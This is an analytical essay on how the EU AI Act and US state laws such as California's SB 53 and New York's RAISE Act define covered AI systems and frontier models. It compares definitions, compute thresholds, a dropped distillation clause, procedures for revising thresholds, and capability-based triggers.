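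A European Parliament briefing by Madiega (2023), *Artificial intelligence act*, nevertheless described the proposed definition as "technology-neutral". That description is fair if neutrality means treating existing techniques alike, because the annex named nearly all of them. But the definition was not future-proof, since the proposal relied on the Commission to add new techniques to the annex later.

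EU governments found the list too broad. In December 2022 their version dropped the annex and kept only machine learning and the logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Parliament preferred wording close to the OECD's, and the final Act largely follows the definition that the OECD adopted in November 2023. The Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input it receives, how to ...".

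According to the Act's preamble, the definition takes this approach because it should be flexible enough for rapid technological change and should exclude simpler traditional software, including systems that only execute rules written by people. The preamble still names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that make inference possible, so only the statistical group is gone.

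### What counts as inference

The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July. The guidelines interpret some parts of the new definition very broadly. "Machine-based", for example, includes quantum computers and even biological systems that can compute. Inference is harder to interpret, because fitting a line to data is a simple form of it.

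The guidelines exclude several kinds of system that can infer "in a narrow manner". Under them, a shop that predicts tomorrow's sales from the average of past sales does not have an AI system, but an energy company that combines meter readings, weather forecasts and customer behaviour to predict consumption does. The guidelines do not make clear whether a shop has an AI system if it predicts sales with a linear regression on temperature and day of the week.

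Some of the examples are hard to reconcile:

| Technique | Treated as AI | Treated as outside the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Detecting spam or fraud | Approximating cloud physics to speed up a weather simulation |
| Search | "Search and optimisation methods" that work from encoded knowledge | A chess program that searches through possible moves |
| Expert systems | Early systems for medical diagnosis | "Certain non-AI medical device expert systems" |

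A developer therefore can't tell from the technique alone whether the Act applies. The system's purpose, its performance and how long people have used the method all seem to count. Under the guidelines, use "in consolidated manner for many years" is one sign that a system does only basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objects most strongly to this criterion in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

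ICCL is right that a system's age is weak evidence of whether it infers, and age is also weak evidence of whether it causes harm. The EU's Court of Justice could cite a long safety record when it exempted older plant-breeding techniques from GMO law, but a scoring formula may have treated people unfairly for decades. The criterion would also shrink the law's coverage over time, because today's language models will eventually have been in use for many years.

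The guidelines list logistic regression, an old statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, among the established optimisation methods that fall outside the definition. ICCL argues that this exclusion applies only when the method speeds up some other calculation, and that a welfare office using it to decide who receives benefits still has an AI system. If ICCL is wrong, the office could avoid the Act's duties for high-risk systems by choosing logistic regression over a neural network that makes almost the same decisions.

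Covering too many systems does less harm than covering too few. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements, because the Act's duties depend mostly on how people use a system. If the definition covered the sales spreadsheet, its owner would normally have no duties. So a broad definition was less of a problem than critics of the 2021 list feared, at least where a second test based on use follows it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may prefer a broader reading.

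### Three phrases that describe foundation models

The laws on the most advanced models use narrower technical phrases, which probably share an origin. In 2021 researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, that people can adapt to many tasks. This definition described the language models of the time well, and the EU, the Biden administration and California each put parts of it into law.

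In self-supervision, a model learns from unlabelled data by using the data itself as the answer key, as a language model does in pre-training. Reinforcement learning is not self-supervision. The table applies the three laws' phrases to several systems that developers have built or plausibly could build.

| System | "Self-supervision at scale" (EU AI Act) | "At least tens of billions of parameters" (Executive Order 14110) | "Broad data set" (California SB 53) |
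|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model with 117 billion parameters that uses about 5 billion per token | Fits | Fits, if all parameters count | Fits |
| Language model with ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training | Fits only the pre-training | Depends on size | Fits, because of the pre-training |
| Model pre-trained on text that another model wrote | Fits | Depends on size | Fits if the text covers many subjects |
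| Very large model trained only on DNA sequences | Fits | Depends on size | Probably does not fit |
| Six separate models of 8 billion parameters, linked by software | Fits each model | Does not fit | Fits each model |

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model mentions training "with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale" only as an example, introduced by the words "including where". The conditions a model must meet concern its generality and the range of tasks it can perform. A model trained entirely by reinforcement learning could meet them, so the phrase can become outdated without changing what the Act covers.

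The European Commission added a practical test that combines a threshold of 10^23 operations with the type of output and is more closely tied to current products. The draft threshold was 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. A hundred Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed perform 10^23 operations in about 29 days, so a fairly small developer of an ordinary chatbot can exceed the threshold.

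According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, the Commission chose language, and images or video made from text, because the Act's preamble associates these outputs with models that handle a wide range of tasks. The test covers some models that are too narrow, and it can also miss general ones. A robotics model that outputs movements could learn hundreds of household and factory jobs without producing language, images or video. It would fail the practical test but might well meet the Act's definition, and its developer would have to decide whether it did from the words "significant generality".

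President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made technical features conditions of its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis from the research institute LawAI, quotes the definition. A model had to be trained on broad data, "generally" use self-supervision, contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", apply to a wide range of contexts, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Even a dangerous model fell outside the definition if it failed any of these conditions.

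Parameter count was already becoming a less reliable guide to capability. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (2024) has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The Llama model scores much higher on standard tests of knowledge, but only GPT-3 would meet a threshold of tens of billions of parameters. By the formula 6ND, training took about 3 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3 and 7 × 10^23 for the Llama model, so compute at least ranks the two correctly.

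Sparse models distort the count in the other direction, because they contain many groups of parameters but use only a few for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the sparse model in the table, has about 23 times as many parameters as it uses for each token. The order's word "contains" suggests counting all of them, which makes the model look large, while a compute threshold reflects only those it uses. Both counts are valid, since the unused groups still store things the model has learned. But two models with the same parameter count can now differ more than twentyfold in the compute they need per token.

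Developers can also change the count after training. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, lists distillation, quantisation, pruning and sparse upcycling as cheap ways to derive a capable model from an existing one. They affect a parameter limit in different ways. Pruning deletes the less useful parameters, so it can bring a model below the limit. Quantisation stores each parameter less precisely and leaves the count unchanged. Sparse upcycling copies parts of an ordinary model to make a sparse one, which raises the count. (The Center describes all four as producing smaller models, but an upcycled model is larger than the original.)

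The six linked models in the table have 48 billion parameters in total, the same number as a single model that would meet the condition. The system may be little more capable than its best model if the software only sends each question to the most suitable one, but it could be considerably more capable if the models divide up a long task and correct each other's work. Both the order and the state laws define a *model*, so neither clearly covers a system whose abilities come from combining several. The AI Act regulates AI systems too, but its systemic-risk duties apply to models.

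The parameter condition had little practical effect. The order's reporting duties instead used a threshold of 10^26 operations, which was to apply until the Commerce Department set other technical conditions. President Trump later revoked the order.

California defines a frontier model as a kind of foundation model, which must be "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same three conditions. A model must also exceed 10^26 operations to be covered, so these conditions can only exempt some large models.

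Almost all leading models still begin with pre-training on varied text, and the wording doesn't require that people wrote it, so reinforcement learning and synthetic data cause less trouble here than they might seem to. A model that learned only by playing games or controlling machines might have no "data set" in the usual sense, but so far such models have been specialized.

Specialized models are the more serious gap. A company could train a model on DNA and protein sequences with 2 × 10^26 operations, and California could not treat it as a frontier model if a court found the data too narrow. Yet the first danger listed in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk is expert-level help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Biden's order, by contrast, had a separate, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Under California's law, a company that built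 a model purely for hacking could also argue that the model was not "designed for generality of output".

A court might read "broad" generously, as British judges did with "embryo", but that would be harder here because breadth is part of what distinguishes a foundation model. The annual review that SB 53 requires may not help either. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), officials must consider updating the definition of "frontier model" and the two definitions of developers, but the list omits "foundation model", whose definition contains the wording about data.

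### New York's clause on distilled models

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, defined a frontier model as one that required more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs, or one distilled from such a model. By including distillation, the legislature tried to cover a method that lets capable models stay below a compute threshold. In *NY State has a new frontier model bill*, a supporter considered this the biggest difference from earlier proposals, such as California's vetoed SB 1047.

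Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a distilled model counted only if all of these were true:

- The model it learned from exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million.
- The developer used a "supervised learning technique", in which a model learns from examples with given answers.
- The new model was smaller than the original and had "similar or equivalent capabilities".
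- The compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

The Act's duties then applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models.

Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the bill, explained the clause in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that without it the bill would not cover cases like DeepSeek, whose cheap models some people suspected of having learned from OpenAI's. But he conceded that even with the clause, the bill would not have covered DeepSeek's V3, because he did not think the OpenAI model behind it had taken 10^26 operations to train.

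The cost condition excluded other important cases. The bill's figures of 10^26 operations and $100 million imply that a dollar buys 10^18 operations. At that price, fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen model on DeepSeek's examples, which took about 8 × 10^20 operations, cost roughly $800. Including all of Alibaba's original training, the total was only about $3.5 million. The $5 million minimum protected students and small companies, but it also excluded the most efficient distillation. It would have excluded more as computing became cheaper. If the price halved, a developer could use 10^25 operations without exceeding $5 million.

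The description of distillation was also already becoming dated. Traditionally, a developer trained the smaller model to match the probabilities that the larger one assigned to every possible next token. Toner (2026) testified to a US Senate committee that distillation now means prompting one model for outputs that can train another. The New York wording covers this newer method, but LawAI notes that developers also use strong models as judges in reinforcement learning, which is not supervised learning. A developer who relied on such a judge, or whose new model was as large as the old one, could argue that the clause did not apply.

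Proof would also have been difficult, because a developer that learned from a rival's model might not know that model's size or training compute, and an outsider would struggle to show that distillation had happened. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

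### Why New York dropped the clause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that it placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that they removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost condition and adopted California's definition almost word for word. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

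A good argument for the change is that a developer can now use the same calculation in both states. The developer also no longer has to decide whether a small model's capabilities are "similar or equivalent" to a large one's, a comparison that a technical definition is supposed to make unnecessary.

The AI Alliance (2025), an association of open-source developers that opposed the measure, had also warned that duties on companies that "build AI derived from frontier models" could discourage them from publishing models that start-ups need. The start-ups had little to fear directly, because of the $100 million spending condition. The Alliance further objected that efficient small models already competed with the largest ones, which made the number of operations a bad proxy for risk. This criticism of the threshold is reasonable, but it supports keeping a clause that covers some of those small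 models.

The clause would probably have affected few companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, asked OpenAI's o3-pro model how many distilled models it would cover, as he describes in *RTFB*. The answer was probably none in mid-2025, but by 2029 about six companies in addition to the six or so that would train frontier models themselves. A chatbot's forecast is weak evidence, but most expensive distillation plausibly happens inside the leading companies. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* points out that these companies routinely distil their own models to offer customers cheaper versions.

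Those companies remain subject to the amended Act because of their largest models, so for them the loss mainly affects individual products. They must publish reports on new frontier models and on each "substantially modified version" of one. It is unclear whether a distilled model, which has its own parameters, counts as a modified version of the model it learned from. If it does not, a company can release a cheap model with most of the original's abilities without publishing a report on it.

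The loss of this clause matters more for companies that never train a model above 10^26 operations themselves. Legislators dropped the only provision aimed at such companies a few weeks after American developers disclosed large-scale distillation. The clause would have missed many of these cases, but the legislature could have rewritten it to cover any model that learned substantially from a frontier model, regardless of method or size.

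Unless such a clause set a minimum amount of copying, it could cover almost every new language model. According to LawAI, Elon Musk testified in 2026 that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Ordinary web pages also now contain a lot of AI-written text.

Another option is to count the stronger model's training compute towards the weaker model's total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends this and reports that the Commission's draft guidelines did the same, though the final ones count only the compute used to generate the training data. Counting all of the stronger model's training compute would remove the need to define "similar capabilities". But if that compute exceeded 10^26 operations, every model that learned from the stronger one would exceed California's threshold too, including one that a student fine-tuned for $25. Legislators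 would therefore still need a minimum like New York's $5 million, and would again have to choose between sparing small developers and covering the cheapest ways to copy a dangerous capability.

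## Periodic revision: who may change the definition, how fast and in which direction

Judges can't change a threshold of 10^26 operations, but legislators can give someone else the power to do so. Drafters in the EU and California have tried several procedures, which differ in who may propose a change, what evidence counts and who can stop it. By early December 2026 none of these procedures had changed a compute threshold. The nearest thing to a revision was in the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, where the threshold for general-purpose models rose from 10^22 operations in the draft to 10^23 in the final version.

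### The Commission's power under Article 51(3)

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations by a delegated act, a binding measure it adopts under powers given to it by the legislators. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators of capability. Only the Commission can start the process, and it doesn't have to act except "when necessary" to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art.

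The Commission first consults experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. It then adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Each has three months to object and can extend this by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block the act, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Neither can amend it. A new number could apply about four months after the Commission publishes a draft, or sooner if both institutions announce early that they will not object.

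The article lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as reasons to change the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware, which makes large training runs cheaper and more common, is a reason to raise it. The Commission can therefore move the threshold in either direction without departing from the text.

So far it has chosen neither. At the central estimate of algorithmic efficiency, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in 27 months, about the time since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The unchanged limit therefore now leaves out models whose capabilities would have required far more compute than the limit in 2024.

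The Commission can also reach such models by designating them individually, even if they fall below 10^25. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists this power and the lower EU threshold among the main differences from American bills. Designation makes revision less urgent, but officials have to find each model and justify designating it.

### How California ended up with an annual report

California's legislature has twice considered letting an agency change the compute threshold. The first bill, SB 1047, was an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Its initial threshold was 10^26 operations and a compute cost of more than $100 million. According to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the state's Government Operations Agency would have taken over setting the compute threshold by 1 January 2027, along with a separate one for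 fine-tuned models. If the agency missed that date, the old definition would have stayed in force until it acted. According to LegiPlex's summary of the bill, a board would also have had to approve the agency's regulations before they took effect.

The agency could not change the cost conditions, which the bill only adjusted for inflation. It would therefore have had less power than it seemed to have, because it could exempt models by raising the compute threshold but could hardly add any by lowering it. The bill's figures imply a price of $1 per 10^18 operations. At that price, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $10 million, which is too little to meet the cost condition, so lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not have covered any more models.

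Cheaper computing would have made this worse. Suppose inflation is 3% a year and the price of an operation halves every two years. After four years the cost condition would rise to about $113 million, enough for 4.5 × 10^26 operations. A model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations would fall outside the law, whatever compute threshold the agency chose.

Early drafts of SB 53, the law that California did enact, gave a similar power to the state's Attorney General. According to a July 2025 Assembly committee analysis, the Attorney General could update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation so that the bill kept up with technological advances. Ordinary rulemaking in California includes at least 45 days of public comment and a legal review of up to 30 working days, so a new threshold could have applied about four months after the Attorney General proposed it.

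The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless it was amended. By September the legislature had removed the Attorney General's power, a change the California Assembly committee attributed to the opposition's concerns. In the same round of changes, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also describes a law weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

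Only an annual report remained. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law), the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department sends its recommendations to the Legislature and cannot change the definitions itself.

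The Department has to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and should align with a federal definition where this suits the law's purposes. It also has to weigh the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. Finally, it has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These last criteria favour compute and revenue over tests of capability, which a developer can't run until it has trained the model. None of the criteria covers how dangerous models below the threshold have become, although the Department could consider this as part of its general duty to assess recent evidence.

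For the first review, the California Department of Technology accepted written input only until 1 June 2026, several weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the submissions could not take the break-in into account. As of August, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of reports due to the Legislature, showed none filed.

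A recommendation to change the number also needs a bill, a majority in both houses and the governor's signature. An ordinary California statute takes effect at the start of the following year at the earliest, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would normally change the threshold in January 2028. The Legislature can change it within weeks by passing an urgency statute, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Legislators can also propose a new number at any time, even without a report.

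| Procedure | Who starts a change | Evidence | Who can block it | Shortest realistic time | Threshold changed so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | European Commission | State of the art, including algorithms and hardware | Parliament or Council | About 4 months from draft | No |
| SB 53, as enacted | Department of Technology recommends, a legislator proposes | Other thresholds, stakeholders' views, early notice, simplicity, verifiability | Either house or the governor | Weeks with a two-thirds vote, otherwise about a year | No, first report due 1 January 2027 |
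| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney General | Technological advances | State legal reviewers and courts | About 4 months from proposal | No, legislators removed the power |
| SB 1047 | Government Operations Agency | Set out in the bill | The board | About 4 months, plus the board's approval | No, the governor vetoed the bill |

### Schedules and sunset clauses

Legislators can also set the threshold to change without a new decision each time. The simplest way is to write a schedule into the statute, for example 10^26 operations this year and 3 × 10^26 in two years. Developers can plan around the schedule, and lobbyists have only one chance to influence it.

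A schedule can fail because it depends on a forecast. Pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024. If American officials had followed that trend from 2023 and raised the threshold of 10^26 operations fivefold every year, it would be 1.25 × 10^28 in 2026. The leading models of 2026 took about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), so the law would cover no model. A schedule that lowered the threshold as algorithms became more efficient would be just as uncertain, since estimates of the rate of improvement vary widely.

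A sunset clause makes a law, or part of it, expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. SB 53's threshold stays in force if the legislature does nothing, even once it is outdated. A sunset clause would make it expire instead, which would give the law's supporters a strong reason to revisit it before the deadline.

An expiry date may not make legislators agree on a revision. The Export Administration Act of 1979, which authorised the American computer controls, expired in 1994 and, after a short renewal, again in 2001, because Congress could not agree on a successor. Presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers. A state AI law might have no such fallback, and opponents could end it by delaying a vote.

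Legislators could reduce this risk by choosing what happens on the expiry date. The old threshold could remain in force, as in SB 1047, or it could fall to a tenth of its value unless an agency sets a different one. The second option would give companies that dislike the lower threshold a reason to help the agency finish its work.

### A threshold relative to the largest training run

A relative threshold follows the industry without a forecast. If C_max is the compute of the largest training run so far and f is a fixed fraction, the threshold is

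T = f × C_max

If f = 1/10 and the largest training run used 10^27 operations, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26. When someone trains a model with 3 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26. The rule keeps the list of covered models short because most new models are much smaller than the largest ones. Kumar and Manning expected only about 15 new models a year to use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run.

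The table shows what the rule would miss. It assumes that the compute used in the largest training run triples every year, that training a model that can give useful help with a biological weapon takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026, and that better methods cut this requirement by a factor of 2.8 each year.

| Year | Largest run so far | Relative threshold (one tenth) | Compute needed for the dangerous capability |
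|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | 3.0 × 10^27 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | 9.0 × 10^27 | 9.0 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 2029 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 9.1 × 10^24 |

In 2026 the law covers a dangerous model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. A year later the threshold has risen and the law no longer covers that model, although its capabilities have not changed. By 2029 a developer can train an equally dangerous model with about one three-hundredth of the threshold then in force. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would still cover the original model, but it would also miss equally dangerous models trained from 2027 on.

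Legislators could keep every model on the list for, say, five years after it first qualifies. At 15 new models a year, the list would level off at about 75. This would solve the problem of released models, but not the problem of new models that reach the same capability with less compute.

A relative rule gives developers good advance notice. The largest run so far can't shrink, so the threshold never falls, and a developer who is below it when training starts will still be below it at the end. However, leading companies seldom publish their training compute, so a regulator would have to collect the figures in confidence and publish the threshold. Anyone could then multiply the threshold by ten to find the leader's compute.

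Another possible objection is that a law's scope should not depend on what private companies do. California's Supreme Court considered a similar objection in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), about a proposal in the city of Alhambra to pay firefighters at least the average wage of firefighters in the city and county of Los Angeles. The court found no unlawful transfer of legislative power, partly because Los Angeles had its own reasons not to pay too much. The same reasoning applies fairly well to training runs. A run of 10^27 operations costs about $1 billion at the price used above, so no company would enlarge one merely to exempt its smaller models from reporting duties.

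A law can also rank companies and cover a fixed number of them. California state senator Josh Becker proposed the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December 2026. The bill would limit how much of their computing power leading developers may use on AI systems that design stronger successors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Becker wants it to apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, which he did not name. A list of five never grows, but the sixth company is exempt even if its models are almost as capable as the fifth's.

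### The 2026 dispute over direction

Whether an agency or a formula updates a threshold, the correct new value depends on what the threshold is for. In October 2023 the American threshold of 10^26 operations marked a certain level of capability and was also about five times the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model of the time. To preserve that level of capability, officials would now need to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10^24, at the central estimate of algorithmic efficiency. To keep it at five times the compute of the leading models, they would need to raise it to 5 × 10^27. Both are faithful updates of the original number, but they differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

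This disagreement became public in late 2026. Anthropic proposed a federal threshold of 10^25 for large developers, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation on risks including biological attacks and loss of human control. David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected on 30 November. According to EconoTimes, he argued that such a limit would cover start-ups and independent developers whose models are far less capable than the leading ones, and that rich companies could absorb the costs more easily.

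The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants much lower limits. Its draft treaty to prevent the development of superintelligence would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. The next table compares these limits, using the price of $1 per 10^18 operations.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Compute cost of a run at the limit | Examples of models it adds |
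|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | California, New York and Illinois | $100 million | Leading models of 2026 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, Anthropic's proposal | $10 million | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B |
| 10^24 | MIRI's draft treaty (ban) | $1 million | DeepSeek V3, Qwen2.5-32B |
| 10^22 | MIRI's draft treaty (monitoring) | $10,000 | GPT-3, Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model |

Sacks is right that many start-ups can afford a $10 million training run, and fixed compliance costs would burden them more than larger developers. A cost of $1 million would add 10% to that run but only 0.1% to a $1 billion one. But whether start-ups would have to pay depends on how Congress defines a large developer. California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would exempt nearly all of them. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against a limit of 10^25 on its own, as in the EU, than against the same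 limit combined with a test of the developer's size.

His comparison with the leading models also leaves out danger. A model trained with a hundredth of their compute is unexceptional today, but by the central estimate it is about as capable as one that would have taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2023, twice the threshold at which the Biden administration wanted to be notified. Someone who thinks officials were too cautious in 2023 can consistently reject 10^25 now, but anyone who thought the original number was right, and who worries about what models can do rather than how they rank, should find 10^25 too high.

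Sam McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, which implies that a limit of 10^25 rather than 10^26 would bring more of Anthropic's products under the law. By supporting the lower limit, Anthropic would be asking itself as well as its competitors to do more, although a company of its size can easily afford the paperwork.

MIRI's limits follow from a different aim. A reporting law can tolerate some misses, but a single violation could defeat a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence. Lower limits stay effective for longer as algorithms improve. At the central estimate of efficiency gains, a limit of 10^24 would last four and a half years longer than one of 10^26. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, since otherwise even a very low limit would eventually fail. But the treaty would forbid anyone to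 repeat training runs that Chinese companies completed in 2024, which makes it far harder to negotiate than any of the reporting laws.

### California's November 2026 review

California's governor started a second, faster review after the summer's incidents. On 18 September Newsom gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of a bill that he had vetoed two years earlier. But the power to revise the threshold was not among the questions it put to the agency. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked about these possible changes, among others that the agency might add:

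- placing independent verification organisations inside the laboratories of large developers
- having such organisations check the developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control

The state released the resulting report on 18 November, two months after the order. According to the Governor of California's summary, the report recommends independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and state authority to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The summary contains no new compute threshold.

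One recommendation could nevertheless make the threshold less important. It would have the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. Taken literally, this would reach many more start-ups than a limit of 10^25 operations, since it has no minimum size. The standards might be very light for small companies, but then officials would again need some way to tell small and large developers apart.

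These are also only recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), but legislators began sooner. On 7 December, the first day of the new session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced a bill in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The bill would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

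A serious incident led to proposals for wider coverage within five months, while the scheduled review of the definitions had yet to produce its first report. This is a reason to let events trigger reviews in addition to the scheduled ones. But reviews that follow an incident tend to concentrate on what went wrong in it. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that the definition of incidents was narrow, and the governor's questions were mostly about incidents and oversight. Models that have fallen below the threshold may not attract attention until one of them causes harm.

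### The costs of revising a number

The legal waiting periods are short compared with the time officials take to decide. The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 1.4 in four months and 2.8 in a year. That matters little for a threshold that legislators chose to the nearest power of ten, but the error becomes serious when nobody starts the procedure for several years. A duty to publish a decision every year, even a decision to change nothing, would address this better than a shorter comment period. The Department of Technology has such a duty, but the Commission does not.

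Revising too early also has drawbacks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warns that premature rules may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. It also lists which companies the law should cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

Every revision gives companies near the threshold another chance to lobby to move it. Most of the many people who would benefit from better coverage are unaware of the question, while a developer just above the threshold knows exactly what a higher number is worth. Officials may also depend on companies for information. They raised the computer export limits based on the industry's sales forecasts. Companies still lobby when the number is fixed, but they concentrate on the original statute. Lobbying had already removed the Attorney General's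 power from SB 53 before it became law. Companies can also change sides. Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed.

Frequent revision can leave developers unsure which threshold will apply to a model they are training. A developer with 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips needs about six months to perform 10^26 operations, so a threshold that changes every quarter could change twice during one training run. Becker's bill would have the state's emergency services office review the bill's computing limits every quarter. Regulators can protect developers by applying a lower threshold only to training that starts after the change. This is fair to companies that planned under the old rule, but the law would still not cover existing models below the old threshold, including any that prompted the change.

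If one state changes its definition, laws that now agree can also diverge. New York and Illinois use the same threshold as California, but theirs would stay the same if California changed its own. A developer might then have to check the same model against three thresholds. SB 53's preference for a federal definition is meant to limit such differences, but it helps only if Congress passes one.

**Delegated power.** A legislature can expressly authorize an agency to change a law's numerical limits, which the US Supreme Court stopped the EPA from doing without such authority under the Clean Air Act. *Loper Bright* did not end such powers. Legislators may still reasonably hesitate to let an agency decide whom a law covers. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would let officials adjust its threshold by rule. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative,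 would similarly start at 10^26 and let a commission change the number by regulation.

Legislators can also limit the power without removing it. For example, they could let the agency choose any number between 10^25 and 10^27, or forbid it to move the threshold more than tenfold at once. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, Becker's bill would make the emergency services office publish findings and consider less burdensome options before imposing a limit. For a compute threshold, the most useful restriction would be a stated purpose. An agency told to cover the ten most advanced developers would know to raise the number as training runs grow, and one told to cover every model that can help build a biological weapon would know to lower it.

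## Triggers based on what a model can do or who builds it

A compute threshold meant to catch every model that can help build a biological weapon has to fall as training becomes more efficient, and nobody knows exactly how fast. A capability-based trigger avoids that calculation because it applies once a model can do a specified thing, whether training took 10^26 operations or 10^24. An entity-based trigger instead applies to a company based on what it spends, earns or does. Both avoid some of the problems of counting operations, but ability tests and monetary thresholds can also go out of date.

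### What a capability-based trigger has to specify

Legislators who want duties to depend on what a model can do have to name an ability, choose a test, set a pass mark, decide who runs the test and say when the duties begin. For biological weapons, "dangerous knowledge of biology" is too loose to test, since any good textbook contains some. "Enables someone with a science degree to produce a known pathogen" is more precise, but testers can't ask volunteers to produce one, so they use safer substitutes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes the substitutes Anthropic used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They included trials of how much the model helped novices, tasks related to acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions.

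A capability-based trigger therefore still relies on a proxy. A trial with novices measures something closer to the harm than a count of operations does, but it is less exact. Suppose testers give 200 novices a harmless laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one. Ten of the 100 who use only the internet succeed, compared with 25 of the 100 who also use the model. The model seems to have raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. If the law sets the threshold at an increase of 10 points, the trial can't show whether the model has reached it. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many volunteers.

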